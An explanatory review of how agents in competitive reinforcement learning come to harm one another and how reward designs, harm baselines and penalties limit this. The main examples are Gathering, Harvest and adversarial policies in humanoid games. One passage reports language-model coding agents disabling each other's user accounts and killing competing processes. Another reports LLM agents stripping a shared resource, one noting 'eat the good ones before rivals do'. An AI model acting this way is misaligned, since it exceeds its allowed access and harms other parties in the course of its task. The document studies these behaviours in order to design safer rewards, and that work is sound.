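# Harm between agents in competitive reinforcement learning, and the reward designs that limit it

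## How one agent's harm to another is modelled

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its environment and chooses actions, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the agent adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions) to collect more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, such as players in a video game, cars at a junction or software agents working on the same code.

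Agents that share an environment can harm one another. An agent that collects apples can reach an apple before its rival does, but it can also knock the rival out of the game and then collect apples without competition. It can learn to do this even if nobody designed it to be hostile. An agent rewarded only for its own task receives no penalty for ruining another agent's task, so it will tend to learn to do so whenever that increases its reward. Designers can change the reward to discourage harmful interference, but it is difficult to do this while leaving each agent free to pursue its own aims. For example, a penalty that is too broad can produce a racing agent that will not overtake.

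### The Markov game

Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observed that the Markov decision process, the standard model of a single learning agent, can include other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. He proposed using Markov games, a model from game theory, instead. Farina's *Markov (aka stochastic) games* traces this model to Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953. Some researchers use the name "stochastic game", and *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats the two names as interchangeable. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that he wanted to apply reinforcement learning to a kind of competitive video game called "sumo".

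A Markov game consists of

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to $N$;
- a set of states $S$, where a state is a full description of the environment at one moment;
- for each agent $i$, a set of actions $A_i$;
- a transition function $T$, which gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the actions of all the agents;
- for each agent $i$, a reward function $r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$;
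- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one.

At each step, all the agents choose their actions at the same time, and these actions together make up the joint action. The joint action and the current state determine the probability of each possible next state. Each agent then receives its own reward, and the next step begins. In many of the games researchers build, an agent must choose its action after seeing only the part of the state around it.

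A policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each action agent $i$ might take in each situation. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concentrates on Markov policies, under which the action depends on the current state and the step number but not on earlier states. An agent with such a policy therefore cannot retaliate for past harm unless the current state still reflects that harm.

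The return is what an agent collects over the whole run, with later rewards discounted:

$$G_i = r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2 r_{i,2} + \dots$$

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a default discount factor of 0.99 per step. At that rate, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now, so an agent harms another by delaying it, even if the delayed agent eventually receives its full reward.

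In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Huh and Mohapatra (2023) define agent $i$'s objective as maximising its own expected return, where the expectation is taken over the policies of all the agents. If agent A changes its policy, agent B's expected return can therefore change even though B's policy stays the same, and A's objective does not include B's return.

The behaviour that agents settle into may not be good for them. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the usual learning goal is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. If two agents block each other and neither would do better by being the only one to stop, mutual blocking is an equilibrium.

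### Zero-sum and general-sum games

The scope for meaningful harm between agents depends on how their rewards relate. In a two-player zero-sum game, the two rewards add up to zero in every state and for every joint action, so one agent's gain is always the other's loss, as *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* notes. In a general-sum game, the rewards can add up to any number, and the agents may have reason to cooperate. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* introduces the two-player zero-sum game as a special case of the general-sum game.

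In a zero-sum game, a penalty for harm makes little sense because it either leaves an agent's play unchanged or stops the agent from trying to win. Suppose agent A improves its expected return by $g$ over some starting point, so that its opponent B loses exactly $g$. If the designer deducts $w$ points from A's return for every point B loses, A keeps $(1 - w)g$. When $w$ is below 1, A still does best by making $g$ as large as possible, so it plays as before, but when $w$ is above 1, A does best by gaining nothing.

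In general-sum games, harm can destroy value as well as transfer it between agents. If A gains two points through an action that reduces B's return by ten, total welfare, the sum of all the agents' returns, falls by eight. Some of these games are social dilemmas, in which each agent does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all do worse when all act selfishly. Total welfare is a useful but crude measure in general-sum games, since it does not reflect how returns are distributed. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) reports it as "collective return" alongside other measures, on the grounds that no single number adequately tracks a system with mixed incentives.

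Many practical settings mix conflicting and shared interests. For example, two drivers who meet at a junction each want to go first, but neither wants to crash.

### How an action reaches another agent

A can lower B's return by several routes, and each of them turns up in published work.

- It can remove or freeze B. In Gathering, a fruit-collecting game that Leibo and colleagues built, two hits from a player's beam take a rival out of the game for a set time.
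- It can block or delay B. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, describe a small world with a factory that opens only with a key, of which there is just one. An agent that walks off with the key leaves the next agent unable to make anything. In their kitchen world a tall agent puts the salt on the top shelf, and a shorter agent who comes later needs longer to fetch it.
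- It can use up something that both need. In Harvest, a game in the experiments of Hughes and colleagues, apples grow back faster where other apples are still hanging nearby. If the agents strip an area bare, no apple ever grows there again.
- It can lower B's reward directly. Agents in Harvest also carry a fining beam, which costs the user 1 point and the target 50. The target can still move and still collect apples, but it is 50 points poorer.
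- It can disable B's tools. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports on software agents, all copies of one language model, that had orders to rewrite the same program in different programming languages. They disabled one another's user accounts and wrote scripts that killed competing processes.

In the Markov game, only the fining beam works through B's reward function. The other routes work through the transition function, where A's action leads to a state in which B can earn less. The loss may show up many steps later, as apples that B never collects. A designer who checked only B's reward at the moment of A's action would detect the fine but not the other harms, so it makes sense to define harm as a loss of return.

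The definition also does not depend on A's aim. The agent that leaves with the key has finished its own task, and returning the key to its storage place would take extra steps that earn no reward. It is not attacking anyone, whereas the agent that fires a beam at a rival has learned to target that rival. Both behaviours may have the same effect on the harmed agent's return.

### Harm, fair competition and the baseline

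Fair competition also lowers the loser's return. When one player in Gathering takes an apple, its rival can no longer collect that apple, and when it tags the rival, the rival can't collect any apples while it is out of the game. Most people would call only the tagging harmful. The size of the loss does not explain why, because a fast collector might deprive a slow one of more apples over a whole game than a single tag would.

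Collecting an apple and tagging a rival benefit a player in different ways. An apple is worth a point to whoever collects it, with or without a rival in the game. Tagging earns neither player any reward, and Leibo and colleagues point out that competition over the apples is the only possible motive for it. A tag benefits the player who fires only because it removes the rival. The two acts also differ in their effect on the rival. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues count side effects as negative if they impede the future wellbeing or agency of others. A player who has lost an apple can still go after the next one, while a player who is out of the game cannot. These tests agree about Gathering, but they can fail elsewhere. A driver who takes the inside line at a corner gains partly because the other car can no longer use it, yet most racing drivers would consider that a normal part of racing.

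To quantify harm, the designer needs a baseline for what would have happened to the other agent without the action, because the outcome alone doesn't show whether that agent lost anything. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but only the second kills patients who would have lived untreated, and they make up a tenth of everyone who receives it.

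Richens and colleagues argue that harm should be measured against a default action that suits the case, rather than always against inaction. The default might be a placebo when the question is whether a drug does harm, or standard clinical practice when the question is negligence. Inaction is an especially awkward default for agents that share a space, because an agent can obstruct others by doing nothing, as a car does when it stops in its lane.

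The choice of default can also determine whether an act counts as harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) gives an example in which Batman leaves a waiter no tip. Batman has harmed the waiter if the default is that waiters receive tips, but has only failed to benefit him if the default is no tip. The paper notes that in some cases reasonable people can disagree about the appropriate default, and so about whether there was any harm.

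When agents A and B compete, harm to B can be measured against at least three baselines, which are the returns B would get if A were absent, if A gave way, or if A competed as hard as it liked without obstructing B. B's defeat in a fair race may count as harm under the first two baselines, but not under the third. A designer can therefore use the baseline to distinguish harm from fair competition, provided they can specify what fair competition would have looked like, which is easier in a small invented game than in motorway driving.

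### Putting harm into the reward

A designer who can measure the harm an agent does to others can add a harm penalty, which subtracts $w$ times that harm from the reward the agent gets for its own task. The weight $w$ sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of harm. This is a case of reward shaping, the practice of adding terms to a reward function to change what an agent learns.

Reward shaping is often meant only to help an agent find a good policy sooner, without changing which policy is best. One form, potential-based shaping, gives every state a score and rewards the agent for changes in that score. Over a complete run these rewards add up to the same total whatever the agent does, so they cannot make a worse policy look better. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) cites the known result that such shaping preserves a single agent's optimal policies. It then presents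 its own penalties on harmful behaviour as shaping of this kind, and argues that among several agents they make undesirable equilibria strictly worse for the agents who play them, so that the agents move away from them. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because a harm penalty is useful only if it changes which policy is best. A designer who adds one has to accept that the agent will then be solving a somewhat different problem.

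*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents built on language models that do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. A penalty on favours that harmed the absent team cut the rate of harm among what the paper calls trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of requests that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requesting agents' success rate fell by the same amount, so some of the gain in safety came from agents becoming less helpful. Automatic reports of the downstream errors that an edit had caused also substantially reduced harmful favours, but left overall willingness to help high.

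### An example: crossing a field

The following example is the author's own and comes from no published source. It is small enough to work out by hand.

Two agents, A and B, cross a field. Each gets 10 points for arriving and loses 1 point for every step it takes. Whoever arrives first gets 3 more points. There is no discounting. B walks, and A has three options. It can yield and let B go ahead. It can obstruct B, which slows both of them down but slows B more. Or it can overtake B by running, but it loses 5 more points for the extra effort.

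| A's action | A arrives at | B arrives at | A's return | B's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | step 6 | step 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 4 + 3 = 9 |
| Obstruct | step 7 | step 9 | 10 − 7 + 3 = 6 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| Overtake | step 3 | step 4 | 10 − 3 + 3 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

The game is general-sum because the two returns add up to 13, 7 or 11, depending on what A does. The designer can choose among five rewards for A. The next table gives the score of each action under each reward, and A takes the action with the highest score.

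| Reward for A | Yield | Obstruct | Overtake | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 4 | 6 | 5 | Obstruct |
| A's return minus B's | −5 | 5 | −1 | Obstruct |
| A's return plus B's | 13 | 7 | 11 | Yield |
| Own reward minus $w$ × B's loss against yielding | 4 | 6 − 8$w$ | 5 − 3$w$ | Obstruct below $w$ = 0.2, overtake from 0.2 to 1/3, yield above 1/3 |
| Own reward minus $w$ × steps added to B's journey | 4 | 6 − 5$w$ | 5 | Obstruct below $w$ = 0.2, overtake at every $w$ above 0.2 |

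When A is rewarded only for its own return, it obstructs B, even though this gains A only 1 point over running and reduces B's return by 5. Subtracting B's return from A's reward strengthens the incentive to obstruct, since A now gains a point for every point B loses. If B had the mirror-image reward, the game would be zero-sum, even though both agents could have done well under their original rewards. If B's return is added instead, A steps aside and total welfare reaches its maximum of 13, but A no longer races.

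The two harm penalties both use yielding as their baseline but measure different things. Under the penalty on B's loss of return, B loses 8 points when A obstructs it and 3 when A overtakes it, because B misses the bonus for arriving first. With a penalty weight of $w$, A scores 6 − 8$w$ for obstructing, 5 − 3$w$ for overtaking and 4 for yielding, so overtaking scores highest when $w$ is between 0.2 and 1/3. A designer who wants A to race fairly has to choose a weight in that range, since raising it above 1/3 as a precaution makes A always yield.

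Under the penalty on added steps, A overtakes whenever $w$ is above 0.2, even at 50, so $w$ does not have to fall within such a gap. Obstructing adds five steps to B's journey, while overtaking adds none, since B arrives at step 4 whether A runs past it or lets it go ahead. The penalty does not include B's missed bonus, so B's defeat in the race counts as fair competition.

Changing the baseline would produce the same scores as the penalty on added steps. Suppose the designer goes back to using B's return, but compares it with the 6 points B gets when A overtakes. Obstructing then puts B 5 points below the baseline, while yielding does not put B below it at all. The scores are 4 for yielding, 6 − 5$w$ for obstructing and 5 for overtaking.

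At $w$ = 1, A yields if the penalty covers everything B loses compared with what it would get if A yielded, but overtakes if the penalty covers only B's added steps. The definition of harm can therefore matter more than the penalty's weight.

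## Gathering: agents that learn to tag rivals without being rewarded for it

Gathering is a two-player game on a small grid. Each apple a player collects is worth 1 point and grows back after a set number of frames. Players can also fire a beam in the direction they face, and two hits remove the rival for a set time. Leibo and colleagues used the game in 2017 to test whether agents would learn to fight over apples when they were rewarded only for collecting them.

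### Two independent learners

Each player was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return an agent can expect from each available action. The agent saw 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and it chose among eight actions: moving in one of four directions, turning left or right, firing the beam and standing still. An episode lasted 1,000 time steps, and training ran for 40 million time steps, or 40,000 episodes. Each network learned only from its own player's rewards and treated the other player as part of the environment.

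After an agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in situation $s'$, it adjusts its estimate $Q(s,a)$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The rule doesn't include the rival's score, and a tag adds nothing to $r$. The agent can still learn to value tagging through $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, its estimate of the highest return it can get from the new state.

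1. At the start of training the agent acts at random, so it sometimes fires by chance and hits its rival twice.
2. While the rival is out, the agent collects apples that the rival would have taken, and its estimates for situations without a rival rise.
3. The second hit leads to such a situation, so the update raises the estimate for firing even though $r$ was zero. Later updates pass some of that value back to the first hit, and to the turn that lined up the shot.
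4. Once the estimate for firing exceeds the estimate for walking to the nearest apple, the agent fires whenever it has the chance, apart from the occasional random move.

### When a tag pays

Tagging also takes time that the agent could spend collecting apples. A rough calculation, which does not come from the paper, shows when the gain from tagging exceeds this loss. Suppose a player can collect at most one apple every five frames, two players split a limited supply evenly, and aiming takes ten frames in which the tagger collects nothing. The table gives the tagger's net gain in apples from one tag, ignoring discounting and return fire.

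| Apples that grow per frame | Rival out for 25 frames | Rival out for 50 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +1.5 | +4 |
| 0.3 | −0.25 | +1 |
| 0.4 | −2 | −2 |

When 0.2 apples grow per frame, each of the two players collects 0.1 per frame. A player that tags its rival out for 25 frames gets all 0.2, so it collects 2.5 extra apples after losing one while aiming. When 0.4 apples grow per frame, both players already collect as fast as they can, so tagging the rival brings no extra apples, however long the rival stays out.

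Leibo and colleagues varied how long an apple takes to grow back and how long a tagged player stays out. They measured aggression as the number of times agents fired divided by the time both players were in the game. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed the firing rate, the rate almost always rose.

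The firing rate is only a proxy for harm, meaning lost return. Some shots miss, and a tagged agent loses more return the longer it stays out of the game.

### From trained policies to a payoff matrix

To find out whether Gathering is a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues compared it with the simplest games of that kind, in which two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Such a game has four payoffs. Each player gets $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. The game is a social dilemma when all four of these conditions hold:

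1. $R > P$, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. $R > S$, so mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
3. $2R > T + S$, so mutual cooperation gives the pair more in total than one-sided defection does.
4. $T > R$, or $P > S$, or both.

The two parts of the last condition correspond to different motives for defecting. Greed is the motive when $T > R$, since a player gains by exploiting a cooperator. Fear is the motive when $P > S$, since a player facing a defector does better by defecting too. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, for example with $T = 4$, $R = 3$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$. Chicken has only greed, and Stag Hunt has only fear.

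The researchers labeled whole policies as cooperating or defecting, because a Gathering player never makes a single choice between the two. They counted policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperating, because those agents seldom fired, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as defecting. They then drew policies from the two sets, played them against each other for one episode, and entered the scores in the matching cells of a two-by-two table. They repeated this until the averages settled, which gave estimates of $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$ for each combination of apple supply and removal time.

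Some combinations did not satisfy the conditions, but most of those that did were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Players were tempted to remove the rival and take all the apples (greed), and they risked being removed by an aggressive rival (fear). Two aggressive players tended to take turns tagging each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful player facing an aggressive one had none.

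Where the first and third conditions hold, the pair collects fewer apples in total when one or both players are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, it gains less than its victim loses. This is probably because, under the game's rules, an apple starts to grow back only after someone has collected it, so uncollected apples hold back the supply.

The matrix depends on how the researchers chose the two sets of policies, and a moderately aggressive policy may belong to neither. It also leaves out how hard each kind of policy is to learn.

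### Wolfpack, where cooperation is the harder skill

Leibo and colleagues used a second game, Wolfpack, to show why that omission matters. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one touches it, each wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is higher if both are that close. A wolf defects by capturing the prey alone, which leaves its partner with nothing.

Agents in Wolfpack hunted together more often when the joint reward was larger or when they could be farther apart and still earn it. Some found each other first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. The game's payoff matrices included Prisoner's Dilemmas, as in Gathering, but also Chicken and Stag Hunt. Someone who saw only the matrices could therefore mistake the two games for the same problem.

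The paper's third experiment kept the rules the same and varied the agents' discount factor, the number of past steps each agent stored and learned from (called batch size in the paper), and the size of the neural network.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More firing | More lone captures |
| Larger store of past steps | Less firing | Fewer lone captures |
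| Larger network | More firing | Fewer lone captures |

The discount factor probably matters in Gathering because a tag pays off only later. An apple collected 25 steps from now keeps 78% of its value at a discount factor of 0.99, but only 7% at 0.9. A larger store of past steps gives an agent more experience of the other's behaviour. Leibo and colleagues argue that this experience helps agents more with dodging the beam than with aiming it in Gathering, and helps the wolves coordinate in Wolfpack.

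Network size was the only factor that had opposite effects in the two games. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, so the larger network made agents better at the harmful behaviour. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone, so agents used the extra capacity to cooperate. More capable agents may therefore do more or less harm, depending on whether the harmful or the cooperative behaviour is harder to learn.

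### Harvest, where removing rivals can save the apples

In Gathering every apple grows back, but in Harvest the agents can destroy the supply, so removing a rival may protect it. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied a version of Harvest in which agents carried a time-out beam instead of a fining beam. One hit removed an agent for 25 steps, and neither agent received a reward or penalty for it. An empty site had a 10% chance per step of growing an apple if there were more than four apples within two squares. The chance fell to 1% with one or two apples nearby, and to zero with none.

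In the first of three phases, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents wandered and picked apples as they came across them. Tagging brought them no benefit, so they stopped doing it, and the apples stayed plentiful. The agents then became so efficient at picking that no apples were left about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

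From around episode 1,500, the agents learned to tag one another, at first only when apples were very scarce and later when there were more. Tagging reduced the number of active agents, which gave the apples time to grow back, and the total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended.

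Harm to individual agents and total welfare therefore rose together. Whether a tag counts as harm here depends on the baseline. A tagged agent loses up to 25 steps of picking that it would have had if the shot had missed. But it may still be better off than it would be if nobody could tag, because the apples would then often run out.

Perolat and colleagues compared groups with different numbers of taggers late in training and found that a tagger earned more than a non-tagger, whatever the others did. The Nash equilibrium was therefore for everyone to tag, but the average return was highest when seven of the players did not tag.

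The gains were also unevenly spread. When only one of the twelve agents could tag, it drove the others out of one part of the map and harvested it sustainably, while the others mostly exhausted the rest. When all twelve could tag, inequality was greater on maps whose walls made an area easy to guard.

A newer experiment suggests that the recovery is not guaranteed. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) trained ten deep Q-network agents in a rebuilt version of Harvest with a time-out beam. Their average return peaked near 67, then fell to about 50 as they learned to deplete the apples, and did not recover. Wu also tried rewarding agents for their reputation. An agent lost reputation by taking one of the last apples in view or by firing at an agent in good standing. With this reward, returns rose above 110 and the agents spent less time tagged out, so a group can protect the apples without excluding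 so many of its members.

### Gathering with policies written by language models

The 2017 agents were small networks with two hidden layers of 32 units each, and they needed millions of steps to learn to aim. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) also studies Gathering, but uses a language model to write the policy as a computer program. Ten agents run the program on a larger map, and the model revises it three times based on the results. The model was given only the average score per agent in one condition, and was also given measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace in the other, although its instructions were still to maximise the score.

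The following table gives the number of apples all ten agents together collected per step.

| Policy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 1.85 | 3.71 |
| Revised using the average score | 3.47 | 4.58 |
| Revised using the score and social measures | 3.53 | 4.59 |

A simple program that walks to the nearest apple and never fires collected 1.29. In the code Gallego prints from runs with the social measures, each square goes to the agent that can reach it soonest, and no agent fires. The code from runs with the score alone divides the map into strips, but it also has rules for shooting nearby rivals and chasing those already hit once. Gallego considers this fighting a waste of moves. It can't have reduced the harvest much on average, since the two kinds of feedback led to almost the same harvest. The published scores leave out the peace measure, so the evidence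 about aggression comes from examples of code.

All ten agents ran the same program, so these results do not show that language models have solved the 2017 dilemma. The model's task was to raise the average score, which is total welfare divided by ten. A tag that moves apples from one agent to another adds nothing to that average, and aiming wastes time. Gallego acknowledged in the follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), that a shared program replaces the conflict between individual interests with a coordination problem. In that paper, a coding agent redesigned the prompts, feedback and helper functions for a four-agent version of Gathering. The four runs started at between 0.03 and 2.42 apples per step and all finished close to 2.5, with the apples shared almost equally.

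An abundance of apples is also unlikely to explain the peaceful programs. The ten-agent map had about 120 apple sites, and each took 25 steps to regrow, so the agents could collect at most about 4.8 apples per step. The best programs came close to that limit, so the supply of apples restricted them more than the agents' speed did. An agent with its own policy and score would probably still have gained by removing a rival.

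Newer models can also deplete a shared resource when each agent has its own score. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put teams of five language-model agents in a game based on Harvest, where each agent made its own decisions and pursued its own reward. Every team exhausted the apples. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 made them last longest, but in later rounds their agents mostly stopped holding back. One wrote in its notes, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

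### How far abundance can replace a change to the reward

In Gathering, a designer can reduce aggression without changing the reward. When apples grew back fast enough, even agents with a high discount factor did not learn to tag, because one agent could not have collected the extra apples. Shortening the time that tagged agents spent out of the game also reduced firing. Neither change requires the designer to define harm or discourages agents from competing for apples.

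But abundance removes only the reason to tag, and the agent's reward still does not include the rival's return. An agent that keeps learning after apples become scarce should learn to tag by the same four steps as before. Leibo and colleagues compared agents trained under different conditions, so their results do not show how long peaceful behaviour would last if conditions changed.

The supply of apples needed to make tagging pointless also depends on the agents. In the rough calculation above, 0.4 apples per frame was enough for players that could collect 0.2 each. If the players become twice as fast, a player that tags its rival out for 25 frames gains 5 apples and gives up 2. More players would also use up the surplus. A designer who relies on abundance therefore has to increase the supply whenever the agents improve or more are added.

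The result may not carry over to other environments either. In Harvest, agents learned to tag one another even when apples were fairly plentiful, perhaps because an active rival threatened the future supply. Results from a few small maps may also depend on those maps. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained agents on between 1 and 10,000 maps in each of four games and tested them on 100 new ones. Agents trained on fewer maps generally did worse on the new maps. The experiment measured performance, not aggression, so it doesn't show whether an agent that is peaceful on one map would be peaceful on another.

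A designer can add apples to an orchard, but some rewards cannot be made abundant. A race has only one first place, and a player whose task is to stop an opponent from crossing a line succeeds only if the opponent fails.

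## You Shall Not Pass: games in which blocking the other agent is the goal

Agents in Gathering learned to harm each other because it helped them collect apples, whereas in You Shall Not Pass one agent's task is to stop the other. Two simulated humanoid robots start face to face, and the runner tries to reach a line behind the blocker. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues built this game and three other contests to test whether simple competitive games can teach agents complex physical skills (*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, 2017).

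### Rewarding the blocker for the runner's failure

The agents received the following rewards at the end of each episode.

| Outcome | Runner | Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Runner reaches the line | +1000 | −1000 |
| Runner fails and blocker is standing | −1000 | +1000 |
| Runner fails and blocker has fallen | −1000 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum except when the runner fails and the blocker has fallen, in which case the rewards add up to −1000. A blocker that stops the runner but falls over gets zero reward, which gives blockers a reason to stay upright. It still does better than a blocker that lets the runner through.

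Untrained humanoids cannot walk, so they almost never win by chance, and the final reward alone gives them too little to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore started training with a dense reward, which the agents received at every step for basic movement, and then phased it out:

$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R$$

Here $s_t$ is the dense reward at step $t$ and $R$ is the final reward. The term $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ equals 1 at the last step, $T$, and 0 before it. The factor $\alpha_t$ fell steadily to zero over the first 500 training iterations, so the agents spent most of their training on the final reward alone. The two dense rewards were:

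$$s^{\text{runner}} = v - 0.1\lVert a\rVert^2 - 5\cdot 10^{-7}\lVert F\rVert^2 + C - d$$

$$s^{\text{blocker}} = -0.1\lVert a\rVert^2 - 5\cdot 10^{-7}\lVert F\rVert^2 + C + d$$

In both formulas, $d$ is the runner's distance from the line, $a$ is the effort the agent puts into its joints and $F$ is the force of impacts on its body. The term $C$ is +5 while the agent is upright and −5 otherwise, and $v$ is the runner's forward speed. The blocker earns more the farther the runner is from the line. The impact term could hardly discourage a collision, because the researchers limited each component of $F$ to between −1 and 1, where it could reduce the reward by at most half a millionth of a point per step.

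Neither formula has a term for blocking with the arms or for ducking, but the blocker learned to raise a hand to stop the runner, and the runner eventually learned to duck. In two of the other contests, a sumo match and a penalty shootout, the researchers also trained agents whose dense reward never faded, and these lost clearly to agents that had moved on to the final reward. One of them, a goalkeeper, had learned to stand up but not to defend the goal.

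### An opponent that wins lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues froze the policy of a runner that Bansal's team had trained, then trained a new opponent against it. They call this opponent the adversary and the runner the victim. Because the victim no longer learned, training the adversary was an ordinary single-agent problem. The adversary received a positive reward at the end of an episode if it won and a negative one if it did not. It had no access to the victim's network and trained for less than 3% as many steps as the victim had.

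The researchers also tested a "masked" runner, which had the same policy but always saw its opponent in a typical starting position, wherever the opponent really was.

| Opponent | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker from Bansal's team | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The adversary lay on the ground in contorted positions, never standing up, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the runner was masked so that it could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but became almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary had therefore left the path open and harmed the runner only through what the runner saw. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the runner's losses, because opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time. An undated replication, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent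 reinforcement learning*, reports a similar result, with an adversary that won 71% of its games without obstructing the runner.

The rules of a game limit this kind of attack. In the sumo contest, a player that falls over loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the adversary. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of the time, less often than normal opponents did.

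The size of the harm depends on the baseline. The runner won 14% of games against the adversary. It would have won 53% against a normal blocker and over 99% against one that did nothing, so its loss is 39 percentage points by the first baseline and more than 85 by the second. The first baseline seems fairer because opposition is a normal part of the game.

The reward also matters here, because Gleave and colleagues counted any failure by the runner as a win for the adversary, whether or not the adversary was standing. Under the original rewards, by a rough calculation that comes from neither paper, an adversary that stops the runner 86% of the time but always ends up on the ground would average 0.86 × 0 − 0.14 × 1000 = −140. A normal blocker that stops the runner 47% of the time and always stays upright would average 470 − 530 = −60. The normal blocker would score higher as long as it was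 standing at the end of at least 83% of its wins. A modest condition on how an agent wins can therefore change which policy is best, even when the goal is to block the other agent.

### Three rewards for an adversary

Gleave and colleagues rewarded the adversary for winning. A second option is to reward it with the negative of the victim's return. *The Effect of Antagonistic Behavior in Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, Doster and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of this for "purely antagonistic" agents, which try to minimise the victim's value, the return the victim can expect from its current situation. The third option is to reward the adversary with its own return minus the victim's.

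In a zero-sum game, the same policies maximise the adversary's return, the negative of the victim's return, and the adversary's return minus the victim's, because the first two are equal and the third is twice the first. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, pointed out that earlier attacks relied heavily on the game being zero-sum, and changed the adversary's objective to remove that dependence.

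In general-sum games the three rewards can favour different actions. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a small game in which one player chooses between actions A and B and the other chooses among C, D and E. Suppose the victim plays A. The first two columns of numbers below come from the paper, and the other two follow by arithmetic.

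| Adversary's action | Victim's return | Adversary's own return | Negative of the victim's return | Own return minus the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

An adversary that maximises its own return plays C, which is also best for the victim. One that minimises the victim's return plays E and loses a point itself. One that maximises the difference between its return and the victim's does equally well with D or E, because both players get one point less under E than under D.

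The reward therefore determines how much of its own return an adversary will give up to harm the victim. An adversary rewarded with its own return harms the victim only when it gains by doing so. One rewarded with the difference between its return and the victim's will sacrifice up to one point for each point the victim loses. One rewarded with the negative of the victim's return will accept any loss of its own to lower the victim's return even slightly.

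### When the victim's reward is unknown

An adversary can minimise the victim's return directly only if its designer knows what the victim is rewarded for. Fujimoto and colleagues wanted to model a designer who lacks the game's reward function but still wants to impede a trained agent. Their antagonistic agent needs no reward from the game, but it needs the victim's own value estimates, which reflect the victim's reward. They acknowledged this in *Reward-Free Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where they describe such an agent as a type of "cheater".

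That paper tested several agents on Breakthrough, a board game in which each player tries to get a piece to the far side. The victim beat an ordinary learning agent nearly every time. An agent that minimised the victim's value ended training with a win rate of about 40%, although it received no reward for winning. One possible reason is that the victim's value changes after every move, while a win or loss comes only at the end.

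The victim's value is also lower when its win is further away. If a win is worth 1 point and the victim is $n$ moves from a certain win, its value is $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a victim with a value of 0.9 is about 10 moves from winning, and one with a value of 0.8 is about 22 moves away. Lowering the victim's value therefore makes it take longer to win, even if it doesn't stop it from winning.

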